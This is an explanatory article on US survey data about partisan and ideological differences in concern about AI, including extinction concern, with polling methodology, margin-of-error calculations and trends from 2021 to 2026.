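# Political ideology and concern about AI risk: do conservatives worry less than progressives, and does fear of concentrated power explain it?

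## What does it mean to say that conservatives worry less about AI?

In US polls from 2026, Democrats tend to express more worry about artificial intelligence (AI) than Republicans do. People worry about harms ranging from scams and lost jobs to human extinction, which some AI researchers take seriously because systems more capable than people might escape human control. "AI risk" covers all of these harms. "Extinction concern" is worry that AI could end or threaten the survival of the human species. "General concern" is overall worry about AI, measured by questions that don't mention a specific harm.

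There are two claims to examine. The descriptive claim is that conservatives express less extinction concern than progressives, meaning people on the left. The explanatory claim is the acceleration hypothesis: people on the left see AI as speeding up the concentration of wealth and power in the hands of a few companies, people or governments. For that reason, they take its dangers more seriously. (Despite the name, the hypothesis has nothing to do with accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster.)

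Either claim could be true without the other. Conservatives might worry less for reasons unrelated to concentrated power, such as trust in a president of their own party. If left and right feared extinction equally, there would be no difference in extinction concern to explain, but fear of concentrated power might still explain a gap in general concern.

### Party, ideology and two kinds of conservatism

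Most US pollsters report results by party identification, the party a respondent claims or leans towards. This differs from ideological self-placement, where respondents put themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asks about both. In its April 2026 poll, 37% of adults were Democrats and 38% Republicans, including leaners, but only 21% called themselves liberal and 29% conservative, while 48% chose "moderate" (AP-NORC, 2026). Even if every liberal were a Democrat and every conservative a Republican, more than four in ten Democrats did not call themselves liberal, and at least about a quarter of Republicans did not call themselves conservative.

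The apparent size of the mismatch depends partly on how the question is asked. *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology* (Borelli, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey that used a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 10 (very conservative). Among Democrats, 60% placed themselves left of center, 25% at the midpoint and about 12% right of center. Among Republicans, 73% placed themselves right of center and 18% at the midpoint. Some people who would accept the word "moderate" probably choose a number one or two points off center when given this scale.

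The labels "liberal" and "conservative" are also ambiguous. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether they describe a person's policy views or mostly loyalty to one group and dislike of another. People may call themselves conservative because of their church and neighbors and still want higher taxes on the rich.

On at least one question about AI, comparing people by party or by ideology gives similar results. The Texas Politics Project's *August 2026 Texas Statewide Survey Crosstabs* (2026) show what registered voters in Texas expect AI to do to the economy. Among Democrats, 62% expected a negative effect, compared with 34% of Republicans, a gap of 28 points. The gap between liberals (61%) and conservatives (36%) was 25 points. But among liberals, the share expecting harm did not rise steadily with how liberal they were. It was 49% among those who only leaned liberal, 70% among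 the "somewhat" liberal and 61% among the "extremely" liberal. These groups are small and some of the variation is surely noise, but it would be a mistake to assume that people worry more with each step to the left.

Conservatives also differ among themselves. Economic conservatives want low taxes, light regulation and a large role for markets. Social conservatives want to protect religion, the family and traditional morality. Many people are both, but the two outlooks could lead to different views on AI, so a result for one kind of conservative may not hold for the other. An economic conservative who distrusts regulators may see warnings about AI as a pretext for controlling business, while a social conservative worried mainly about children's morals may want the government to restrict chatbots.

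The Texas data suggest that social conservatives may worry less about AI. Only 27% of those who attend church more than once a week expected AI to hurt the economy, compared with 58% of those who never attend. The figure was 33% for voters who call themselves pro-life and 59% for those who call themselves pro-choice. Frequent churchgoers and abortion opponents are also more likely to be Republicans, so these simple breakdowns cannot show whether social conservatism itself makes people calmer about AI. Separating these traits would require an analysis with party, religion and economic views in one model. The Texas breakdowns also include no measure of economic conservatism, and the question was about the economy, not human survival.

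### Six questions that are easy to confuse

Pollsters measure worry about AI in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable, though headlines often treat them as if they were. An invented respondent, Denise, shows why. She is 58, manages a warehouse and votes Republican. Scammers used a cloned voice to defraud her mother, and she expects automation to cost some of her staff their jobs. She thinks human extinction from AI is far-fetched but can't dismiss it entirely, and she believes the United States must stay ahead of China.

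| What the pollster asks | Denise's answer | How she looks |
|---|---|---|
| Are you more concerned or more excited about AI? | More concerned | Worried |
| How serious are the risks of AI? | Very serious | Worried |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | Very unlikely | Calm |
| How worried are you that it will? | Somewhat worried | Worried |
| Is AI developing too fast? | No, about right | Calm |
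| Which issues matter most to your vote? | Prices, then immigration | Calm |

Denise has not contradicted herself anywhere. The questions measure different things.

Asking whether someone is more concerned or more excited about AI measures only how the two feelings compare. A person with strong fears and even stronger hopes counts as excited, and a group can become "more concerned" because its excitement has faded. When a survey asks how serious the risks are, respondents decide for themselves which harms to consider. Denise has fraud and layoffs in mind when she answers "very serious," so her answer isn't evidence that she worries about extinction.

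The two extinction questions measure a belief and a feeling separately. Denise puts the chance of extinction very low, but the outcome is so bad that even a low chance bothers her. Someone else might think extinction fairly likely but worry little, because it seems remote or impossible to prevent. Conservatives could therefore differ from progressives in how likely they think extinction is, in how much it troubles them, or in both.

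People's answers about the pace of AI development reflect their views about policy and foreign rivals as well as their worry about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll from September 2026 in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. In the same poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Whether the poll appears to show a deep partisan divide or almost none therefore depends on which of the two questions is considered.

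Ranking issues is the most demanding test of concern about AI, because voters have to put AI above every other issue. In Texas, 46% of voters expected AI to hurt the economy. But the full results of the same poll, the Texas Politics Project's *Texas Statewide Survey, August 2026* (2026), show that only 1% named AI as the country's most important problem, against 19% for inflation. A low rank is weak evidence that voters are calm about AI, because it may only mean that other problems, such as high prices, worry them more.

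### Who answers the polls

Recruiting a probability panel is one of the two main ways pollsters find respondents. Researchers draw households at random from a national list, so that every household on the list has a known chance of selection, and invite those households to join. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that the list used for its July poll covers about 97% of US households, and that recruiters make contact by mail, email, telephone and in person. About 25% of the sampled households joined the panel, and about 30% of the members invited to the July survey completed it, which gives an overall response rate of 7.4%. Because most of the people selected don't answer, even a probability panel can overstate concern if worried people are more willing to answer than calm ones.

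An opt-in panel consists of volunteers. The polling company YouGov, which carried out the Texas survey, has a US panel of about 1.5 million people and recruits mostly through web advertisements. To approximate a cross-section of the population, YouGov draws a random target sample from a large, high-quality population survey, then matches each person in it with the most similar volunteer by traits such as age, gender, race and education. The method works well if volunteers hold the same opinions as non-volunteers with the same traits. That may not be true for opinions about AI, since people who sign up for online surveys are plausibly more at ease with technology than people who don't.

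In 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all. The title of its report, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, gives the average result across many estimates. A partisan gap (the Democratic percentage minus the Republican percentage on the same question) is partly protected from this error. If opt-in samples understate worry about AI by the same amount in both parties, both percentages will be too low but the gap will be correct. The gap will be wrong if the error is larger in one party than in the other.

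After the interviews, pollsters of both kinds weight the answers so that people from underrepresented groups count for more than one person and people from overrepresented groups count for less. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. In the April poll, weighting lowered the Democrats' share of the sample from 46% to 37% and raised the Republicans' share from 34% to 38%.

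Weighting makes a sample more representative but less precise, because the results depend more on a smaller number of people. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. A design effect of 2 means that a poll of 2,000 people is only as precise as a simple random sample of 1,000. A larger poll can therefore have a wider margin of error than a smaller one. AP-NORC's April poll had 2,596 respondents and a margin of ±2.6 points, while its June poll (AP-NORC, 2026) had 3,040 respondents and a margin of ±2.8 points.

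### How large a gap has to be

A margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from surveying a random sample instead of everyone. According to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, a margin of ±3 points means that if pollsters ran the same survey 100 times, they would expect about 95 of the results to fall within 3 points of the true figure. The margin does not cover errors from leading questions or dishonest answers.

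The September poll reported by Labow makes a good worked example. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults and gave a margin of ±2.9 points. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2140}} \approx 0.021$$

or about ±2.1 points. The published margin is roughly 1.37 times as wide. Precision depends on the square root of the sample size, so the design effect is the square of that ratio, about 1.9. In other words, the 2,140 interviews were worth about 1,140 from a simple random sample. This is a fairly ordinary figure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center gives a design effect of 1.67 for its survey of 1,320 adults about AI in the summer of 2026.

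The ±2.9 applies to all adults together. Each party is a smaller group with a wider margin, and a gap carries the uncertainty of both. Assume that the poll included 700 Democrats and 700 Republicans, and that the design effect was the same in each party. The margin on the gap between 76% and 54% is then

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{1.9 \times \left(\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{700} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{700}\right)} \approx 0.067$$

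or about ±7 points. A gap of 22 points is secure, since the true gap plausibly lies between 15 and 29. A gap of 7 points in the same poll would be borderline: the plausible range would run from about zero to 14.

The 700 is an assumption, but the answer doesn't depend much on it. The April poll had 1,198 Democrats, with a margin of ±3.8 points, and 882 Republicans, with a margin of ±4.3. The margin for the gap between two independent groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which here is about ±5.7 points. The same calculation gives about ±6.2 for the June poll. AP-NORC's July survey was smaller, with 1,165 respondents, and its party margins of ±5.4 and ±6.0 give about ±8 for the gap, so a 7-point difference there could easily be due to chance.

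The Texas Politics Project gives a margin of ±3.58 points for its weighted opt-in sample, but such margins are calculated on the assumption that respondents were selected at random. In a talk to the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Langer (2026) quoted the association's guidance that reporting a sampling margin for an opt-in sample is "misleading". It seems reasonable to treat these margins as minimums, because the real uncertainty is probably larger, by an amount nobody can calculate from the sample itself.

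A change in the gap over time is even harder to establish, because comparing the gap in two polls combines the errors from four groups of respondents. With two polls like the one in September, the margin of error on the change is about ±9 points. Pew Research Center notes that almost any two election polls are too few to measure a change reliably, and that a steady drift across many polls is better evidence.

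In a poll in late May and early June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. AP-NORC asked a similar question in September and found the 22-point gap. Even if one allows ±8 points for the YouGov gap, the two gaps differ by more than sampling error would normally produce. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, but the two pollsters also recruit their panels differently, and small differences in wording could account for some of the difference.

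## How has the partisan gap in general worry about AI changed?

### When conservatives were the warier side

As recently as 2021, research suggested that American conservatives were warier of AI than liberals. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, reported five online survey experiments on the subject. They started from a theory in psychology that conservatives are more sensitive to threat and uncertainty. If that is right, conservatives should see more risk in AI and therefore be less willing to rely on it. Castelo and Ward had in mind narrow AI, such as driverless cars and programs that diagnose disease.

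In the first study, 400 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, read a short introduction to AI. It mentioned two dangers: AI could put people out of work, and it could become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and hurt them. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how risky it was to rely on AI for medical diagnosis, for driverless cars and in general, and how comfortable they would be relying on it for each. They used the same scale to rate how conservative they were on social issues, on fiscal issues and overall.

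More socially conservative participants felt less comfortable with AI. Castelo and Ward measured this link with a standardized coefficient, β, the change in comfort, in standard deviations, when conservatism rises by one standard deviation. With age, gender, income and education held constant, β was −0.13 for medical diagnosis, −0.19 for driverless cars and −0.15 for AI in general. These effects are small, and conservatism on its own accounted for between 1% and 4% of the variation in comfort.

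Castelo and Ward then used mediation analysis to test whether perceived risk explained why more conservative people were less comfortable with AI. For driverless cars, the total link between conservatism and comfort was −0.20. Perceived risk accounted for −0.16 of this, and the remaining −0.04 was too small to distinguish from zero. For medical diagnosis, perceived risk accounted for −0.08 of a total of −0.12. But perceived risk did not explain the link for AI in general, which is the closest of the three to what pollsters usually ask about. More conservative people were less comfortable with AI in general, but they did not clearly see it as riskier (β = 0.08, p = 0.11).

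Castelo and Ward suspected that people asked about "AI in general" think partly of trivial uses with little to fear, such as music recommendations. In their second study, 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from evaluating jokes to diagnosing disease. More conservative people trusted AI slightly less with tasks that have serious consequences (β = −0.04), but ideology had no clear link to trust in AI for trivial tasks. In the third study, 502 people considered either a driverless car or a music recommender. Conservatism predicted higher perceived risk for the car (β = 0.27) but not for the music recommender (β = 0.04), and people who saw more risk trusted AI much less (β = −0.61).

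The last two studies tried to change conservatives' minds through moral reframing, which means arguing for something by appealing to the audience's own moral values. Earlier researchers had found that conservatives were more likely to support universal health insurance when the argument was about having fewer diseased people ("purity") than when it was about everyone deserving to be healthy ("fairness"). Castelo and Ward wrote similar arguments for using AI in healthcare and showed one of the two to each of 400 Americans. The purity argument narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives, but only because liberals liked it less. Average support among liberals was 7.90 after the fairness argument and 7.07 after the purity argument. Among conservatives it was 6.51 and 6.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

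The fifth study had 200 conservative participants and used a stronger text that appealed to purity, tradition and loyalty. Average support was 6.23 among those who read it and 6.26 among those who read a text about fairness and care. The reframing had no detectable effect on perceived risk or trust either.

These results show a correlation between conservatism and wariness in samples of online volunteers whose average age was mostly in the mid-thirties. Castelo and Ward acknowledge that their data fit more than one causal explanation. They could not rule out that conservatives disliked the companies that make AI, such as Google and Facebook, which had a liberal reputation. That caveat looks more important now than it did in 2021, because dislike of particular companies can fade within a few years if their politics seem to change. A general sensitivity to threat presumably can't fade that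 quickly, so it would not easily explain the rapid reversal that followed.

### Pew's question, 2021 to 2026

The best record of the reversal comes from a question that Pew Research Center (2026) has asked a probability panel every year since 2021. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

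Republicans were at first more worried about AI than Democrats, by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that this gap had closed by June 2025, based on a survey of 5,023 adults. Figures in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) show that Democrats were more worried a year later. The table gives the share of each group who were more concerned than excited. A minus sign means that Republicans were more worried.

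| Pew survey | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | about 46% | about −15 | 37% |
| 2023 | 46% | about 59% | about −13 | 52% |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 | 52% |

The 2023 Republican figure is calculated from Anderson and Bishop's statement that the share had fallen by 9 points since then. The 2021 figure is estimated from the rounded partisan gap that Tech Brew reported.

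The reversal came first mainly from falling worry among Republicans, then from rising worry among Democrats. Between 2021 and 2023, worry rose by around 15 points among Democrats and by nearly as much among Republicans, so the gap hardly changed. Between 2023 and 2025, worry fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats. Over the following year, it rose another 5 points among Democrats and barely changed among Republicans.

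These changes don't show up in the national figures. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026.

In both 2025 and 2026, only about one in ten people in each party were more excited than concerned about AI. Republicans who stopped being mainly concerned therefore seem to have moved to the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited".

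Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, with a margin of error of ±1.8 points for the whole sample. If about 45% of them belonged to each party, the margin on the partisan gap is about ±4 points, so the 7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point increase since June 2025 is less certain because its margin is about ±5 points. The swing of about 20 points since 2023 is far too large for sampling error to explain.

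The 2021 survey is slightly less comparable than the others. Roser notes that Pew began the question that year with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may have sounded less threatening than "artificial intelligence (AI)". This could explain part of the rise in worry between 2021 and 2023. The wording difference matters less for the gap, which was about the same size in both years, and the reversal appears even without the 2021 data.

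*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) also found little division between the parties. It used regression, which estimates how much one trait matters when others are held constant. Party predicted none of the study's outcomes, whereas experience with systems such as ChatGPT and trust in science did predict concern. This is weaker evidence that the parties agree than it may appear. If Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust science, and that trust affects how they feel about AI, the resulting difference between the parties will show up as an effect of trust, not party, in a regression that includes both.

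The parties seem to differ in how much they worry about AI. However, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), who surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, described AI as "not a polarized issue", but they also found partisan differences in whether people trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

### Confidence in the government and in companies

Republicans and Democrats were equally worried about AI, but they differed widely on whom they trusted to regulate it. Anderson and Bishop report that in a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats trusted the European Union (54%) than their own country, while 33% of Republicans trusted the EU. In both parties, most people distrusted China to regulate AI effectively (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats).

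This difference was new. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers to the same two questions in 2024, under President Joe Biden, and in February 2026, under President Donald Trump. The figures are the shares of respondents with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in… | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
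| the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

The partisan gap over government swung by 29 points in two years, and the gap over companies swung by 13. The swing over companies is arguably more interesting. Partisans routinely lose confidence in the federal government when the other side runs it, and they would probably have done so here whatever they thought of AI. But the companies didn't change hands, and Democrats and Republicans, who viewed them almost identically in 2024, still moved in opposite directions by similar amounts.

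The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, shows a similar change. Axios reported in May 2026 that the reputation score of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. But the gap was only 1 point for Anthropic, an OpenAI rival that had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models. People therefore seem to distinguish somewhat between AI companies, and a single question about "US companies" averages over those differences.

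The confidence questions show that partisan opinion about AI was already moving before a clear gap appeared in Pew's main question. Low confidence is different from general concern, though, because a person could think that both regulators and companies are incompetent and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

### The polls of 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the first half of the year most closely, because most of the same people answered twice. Annenberg interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, and 1,241 people took part both times. Both times, it asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years would be positive, negative or equally both. In the first wave, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative impact. In the second, 41% and 36% did.

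The gap was 7 points in late winter and 5 in early summer, each with a margin of error of about ±7 points. Mostly the same people answered both waves, and they tended to give similar answers, so the estimate of the change is more precise than it would be with two separate samples. Its margin of error is perhaps 6 or 7 points. The gap may have grown a little between March and July, but a jump of 10 points or more is unlikely.

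Opinions on one AI issue, local data centers, did change sharply over those months. The share of adults opposed to new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats, to 69%, and by 15 among Republicans, to 54%, so the partisan gap, if anything, narrowed.

NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3. Asked to choose, 57% said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits and 34% said the opposite. In a separate question, 46% had negative feelings about AI and 26% had positive ones. NBC's release gives these results only for voters as a whole, so they don't measure the partisan gap.

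The same poll asked which party would do a better job of dealing with AI. 20% chose the Republicans and 19% the Democrats, while 33% thought neither would do a good job. Six months later, AP-NORC found similar results, with 23% trusting the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. So voters did not come to see AI as one party's issue, even as Democrats became the more worried party.

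A Fox News poll on April 17–20 found a wider gap than Annenberg had. Among Democrats, 61% had an unfavorable view of AI, while 53% of Republicans had a favorable one. At most 47% of Republicans can therefore have had an unfavorable view, which makes the gap at least 14 points. Independents were the most negative, at 64%. Fox News interviewed 1,001 registered voters, few of them independents, so the three-point difference between independents and Democrats could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that the gap comes more from Republicans being unusually calm about AI than from Democrats being unusually alarmed.

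The Axios Harris results in May were closer to Annenberg's. Among Democrats, 40% expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. Asked how their views had changed over the past year, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said they had become more positive about AI. This last question is a poor measure of trends because people often misremember what they used to think. Pew's figures, which compare answers given in each year, show Democrats becoming more worried.

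Two polls taken a few days apart in September found partisan gaps of more than 20 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll for *The Economist* on September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". AP-NORC's poll on the pace of AI development, taken on September 24–28, found a gap of 22 points.

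| 2026 | Pollster | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb.–March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45% | 38% | +7 |
| April | Fox News | Unfavorable view of AI | 61% | 47% at most | +14 at least |
| May | Axios Harris | AI will harm my career and wages | 40% | 32% | +8 |
| May–June | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
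| June | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | +7 |
| June–July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | +5 |
| August | Texas Politics Project (Texas only) | AI will hurt the economy | 62% | 34% | +28 |
| September | YouGov for *The Economist* | The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| September | Labow (AP-NORC) | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

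### Did the gap widen over the summer?

Almost every row in the table uses a different question, so the gap's apparent growth from modest to three or four times that size in August may not reflect a real change. The only repeated question in the table is Annenberg's, and that gap did not grow. Pew's yearly series and its two confidence questions also allow like-for-like comparisons, but none of them extends past June.

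Different questions can produce this whole range of gaps without anyone changing their mind. Annenberg's summer wave put every question to the same 1,320 people. The gap was 5 points on whether AI's overall impact on the country would be negative, 9 on harm to personal privacy (74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans), 16 on jobs (66% and 50%) and 21 on the environment (58% and 37%). It was 22 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI (80% and 58%). A pollster who asked about privacy in June and regulation in September could report that the gap had more than doubled even if opinion had not changed.

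Some of these differences presumably carry over from older disagreements, since Democrats are generally more worried than Republicans about the environment and more favorable to regulation. Answers to the question about overall impact depend less on those disagreements. That question also lets people weigh the harms against benefits such as medical research, where 57% of both Democrats and Republicans expected a positive impact in the first wave. The broad questions from Annenberg and Pew seem to be better measures of general concern, and they put the gap at 5 to 7 points in mid-2026.

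YouGov's September question about risk is also broad, but the gap was still 24 points. This may be partly because the figure counts only people who chose "very serious". If many Republicans chose a milder answer, such as "somewhat serious", the gap in the share who see any serious risk would be smaller. That isn't certain, because the gap isn't always larger for the strongest answer. In Annenberg's summer wave, 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans expected a "very negative" impact on the country, a smaller gap than for all negative answers combined.

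Two pairs of polls had similar questions before and after the summer, and in both pairs the partisan gap was much larger in the later poll. In one pair, YouGov asked about the speed of AI in late spring and AP-NORC did so in September. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 12 points lower among Republicans in the second poll and 5 points higher among Democrats.

The other pair is about the economy. In Annenberg's first wave, 45% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on it, a gap of 15 points. The gap among Texas voters in August was 28 points. But Annenberg surveyed adults across the country through a probability panel, while the Texas Politics Project surveyed registered voters in one state through an opt-in panel. Annenberg also offered the answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, whereas the Texas question offered "no impact" instead.

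It seems more likely than not that the gap in general concern widened somewhat after June. Nobody has yet shown this by asking the same question in the same way before and after, and the size of any increase is unknown. The gap has reversed since 2023 whether or not it widened after June.

Republicans still appeared to care about the dangers of AI in the September polls. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers, and the parties were close on both. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competing with countries like China, while Democrats put more on limiting environmental harm. This difference could help explain why many Republicans want AI under firm control but don't think it is developing too fast.

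### Results by ideology

Nearly all of these figures compare parties, while Castelo and Ward measured how conservative people were. In theory, Republicans could have become less worried about AI because calmer voters joined the party and worried ones left, without conservatives changing their views.

The available results by ideology make this unlikely to be the full explanation. In the Texas poll, the gap between liberals and conservatives was nearly as large as the gap between the parties and ran in the same direction, opposite to the direction Castelo and Ward found. But that poll covered only one state at one time, and the question was about the economy. The repeated national comparison available by ideology is about a much more extreme harm, AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about this rose from 42%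 to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

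## Are conservatives less worried that AI could destroy humanity?

By September 2026, conservatives were clearly less worried than liberals about AI ending humanity, with a 17-point gap in YouGov's poll. This difference is recent. In 2023, most polls found about as much concern about extinction on the right as on the left, and one found noticeably more on the right. The answer also depends on how pollsters describe the danger.

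### Extinction concern in 2023

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 found that 61% of American adults saw AI as a threat to humanity. Business Insider reported that 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed, compared with 60% of people who had voted for Joe Biden. Trump voters stood out, since the figure for Biden voters was close to the figure for all adults, and people who had voted for neither candidate must have been less likely to agree than either group.

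Religion may be part of the reason. Evangelical Christians lean heavily Republican, and in the same poll, 32% of them strongly agreed that AI could be dangerous for society, compared with 24% of other Christians.

The largest poll of the year did not show the same pattern. In early April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned. People who examined the breakdowns at the time reported no meaningful difference between the parties. In a sample that large, even a gap of 3 or 4 points would probably have been noticeable.

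A smaller YouGov poll in the summer also found little difference between the parties. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's summary of the results, 75% of Democratic voters and 78% of Republican voters believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,444 adults in April to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last of the five named threats with 4%. About 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans chose AI. This difference probably reflects views on climate change more than views on AI. Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, and Rethink Priorities suggests that some of the Republicans who didn't choose it chose AI instead.

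None of these polls supports the claim that conservatives worried less in 2023. Only the Reuters/Ipsos poll found the right substantially more worried, and it compared voters for two candidates rather than members of two parties. It also asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and people without a firm opinion tend to agree with questions in that format.

### How the wording changes the answers

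Between April and August 2023, the share of Americans who appeared to fear extinction from AI ranged from 4% to 76%, depending on the question.

| Answer counted | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | YouGov, reported by WIOD | 76% |
| AI is a threat to humanity | Reuters/Ipsos, reported by Business Insider | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
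| AI is at least somewhat likely to end the human race | YouGov | 44% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

A statement that AI could "threaten" humanity is easy to agree with, especially when it says "could someday", because a person can agree and still expect humanity to deal with the threat. "End" means that the worst outcome actually happens.

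A time limit also makes a large difference. YouGov's question about likelihood had none, so respondents could imagine an AI built centuries from now. Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years and the next 10. It also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, so people who saw a small chance could choose that instead of "moderately likely".

"Concerned" is the most ambiguous of these words. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. When it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI, 72% said only a little or not at all.

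In YouGov's second poll in April 2023, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. Some believers presumably expect such an end without dreading it. For AI, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely and 46% were at least somewhat concerned, so asking about likelihood rather than concern made little difference to the national result. It could still affect the comparison between liberals and conservatives if one side is more inclined to see a likely disaster as beyond human control.

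YouGov ran this second poll partly because people had criticized the first. In the first poll, YouGov asked about extinction after asking whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether developers should pause their work, and after mentioning fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, presented AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible, which 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned, so the earlier questions in the first poll do not seem to have inflated its result.

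But some of the concern about AI probably appears only when a pollster brings it up. Early in the second poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general. Only 43% were at least somewhat concerned, though anyone worried that AI could end humanity should logically be at least as worried about humanity ending. In the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and AI ranked fifth of the nine causes.

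Some people may also hide a belief that AI could cause extinction because they are embarrassed that it might sound unhinged. Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said they believed this themselves, although people may simply have guessed badly.

A question's wording can change the gap between left and right as well as the overall level of concern. If nearly everyone agrees with a mild statement, the parties can't differ much. This may be why Democrats and Republicans were so close in the summer of 2023. The same pattern appears in the University of Wisconsin–Madison results published in July 2026, where 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society.

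Questions that compare AI with other dangers can mislead in a different way, by making Democrats look less worried about AI than they are. Rethink Priorities also studied reactions to a statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In its first survey on the statement, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons a new sample gave for their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities were more important, and many of them named climate change. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet.

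The summary of that research does not break down the answers by party. But climate change matters much more to Democrats than to Republicans, so Democrats may be more likely to reject the statement because they think climate change is more urgent, even if they are also quite worried about AI.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

YouGov repeated its question about the end of the human race several times after April 2023, and national concern fell before it recovered. In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults were at least somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 36% a year later (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*) and 37% in a March 2025 YouGov poll. By June 2025 it was back to 43% in a survey of 1,112 adult citizens (YouGov, 2025).

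The first sign that Democrats were more worried came in the middle of this recovery. In an April 2025 poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity, as did 56% of all adults. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) describes the sample as nationally representative but doesn't give its size. If the poll included about 1,000 people, as is common, the 7-point gap could be due to chance. Eichen and his colleagues treated the result as evidence that the parties broadly agreed.

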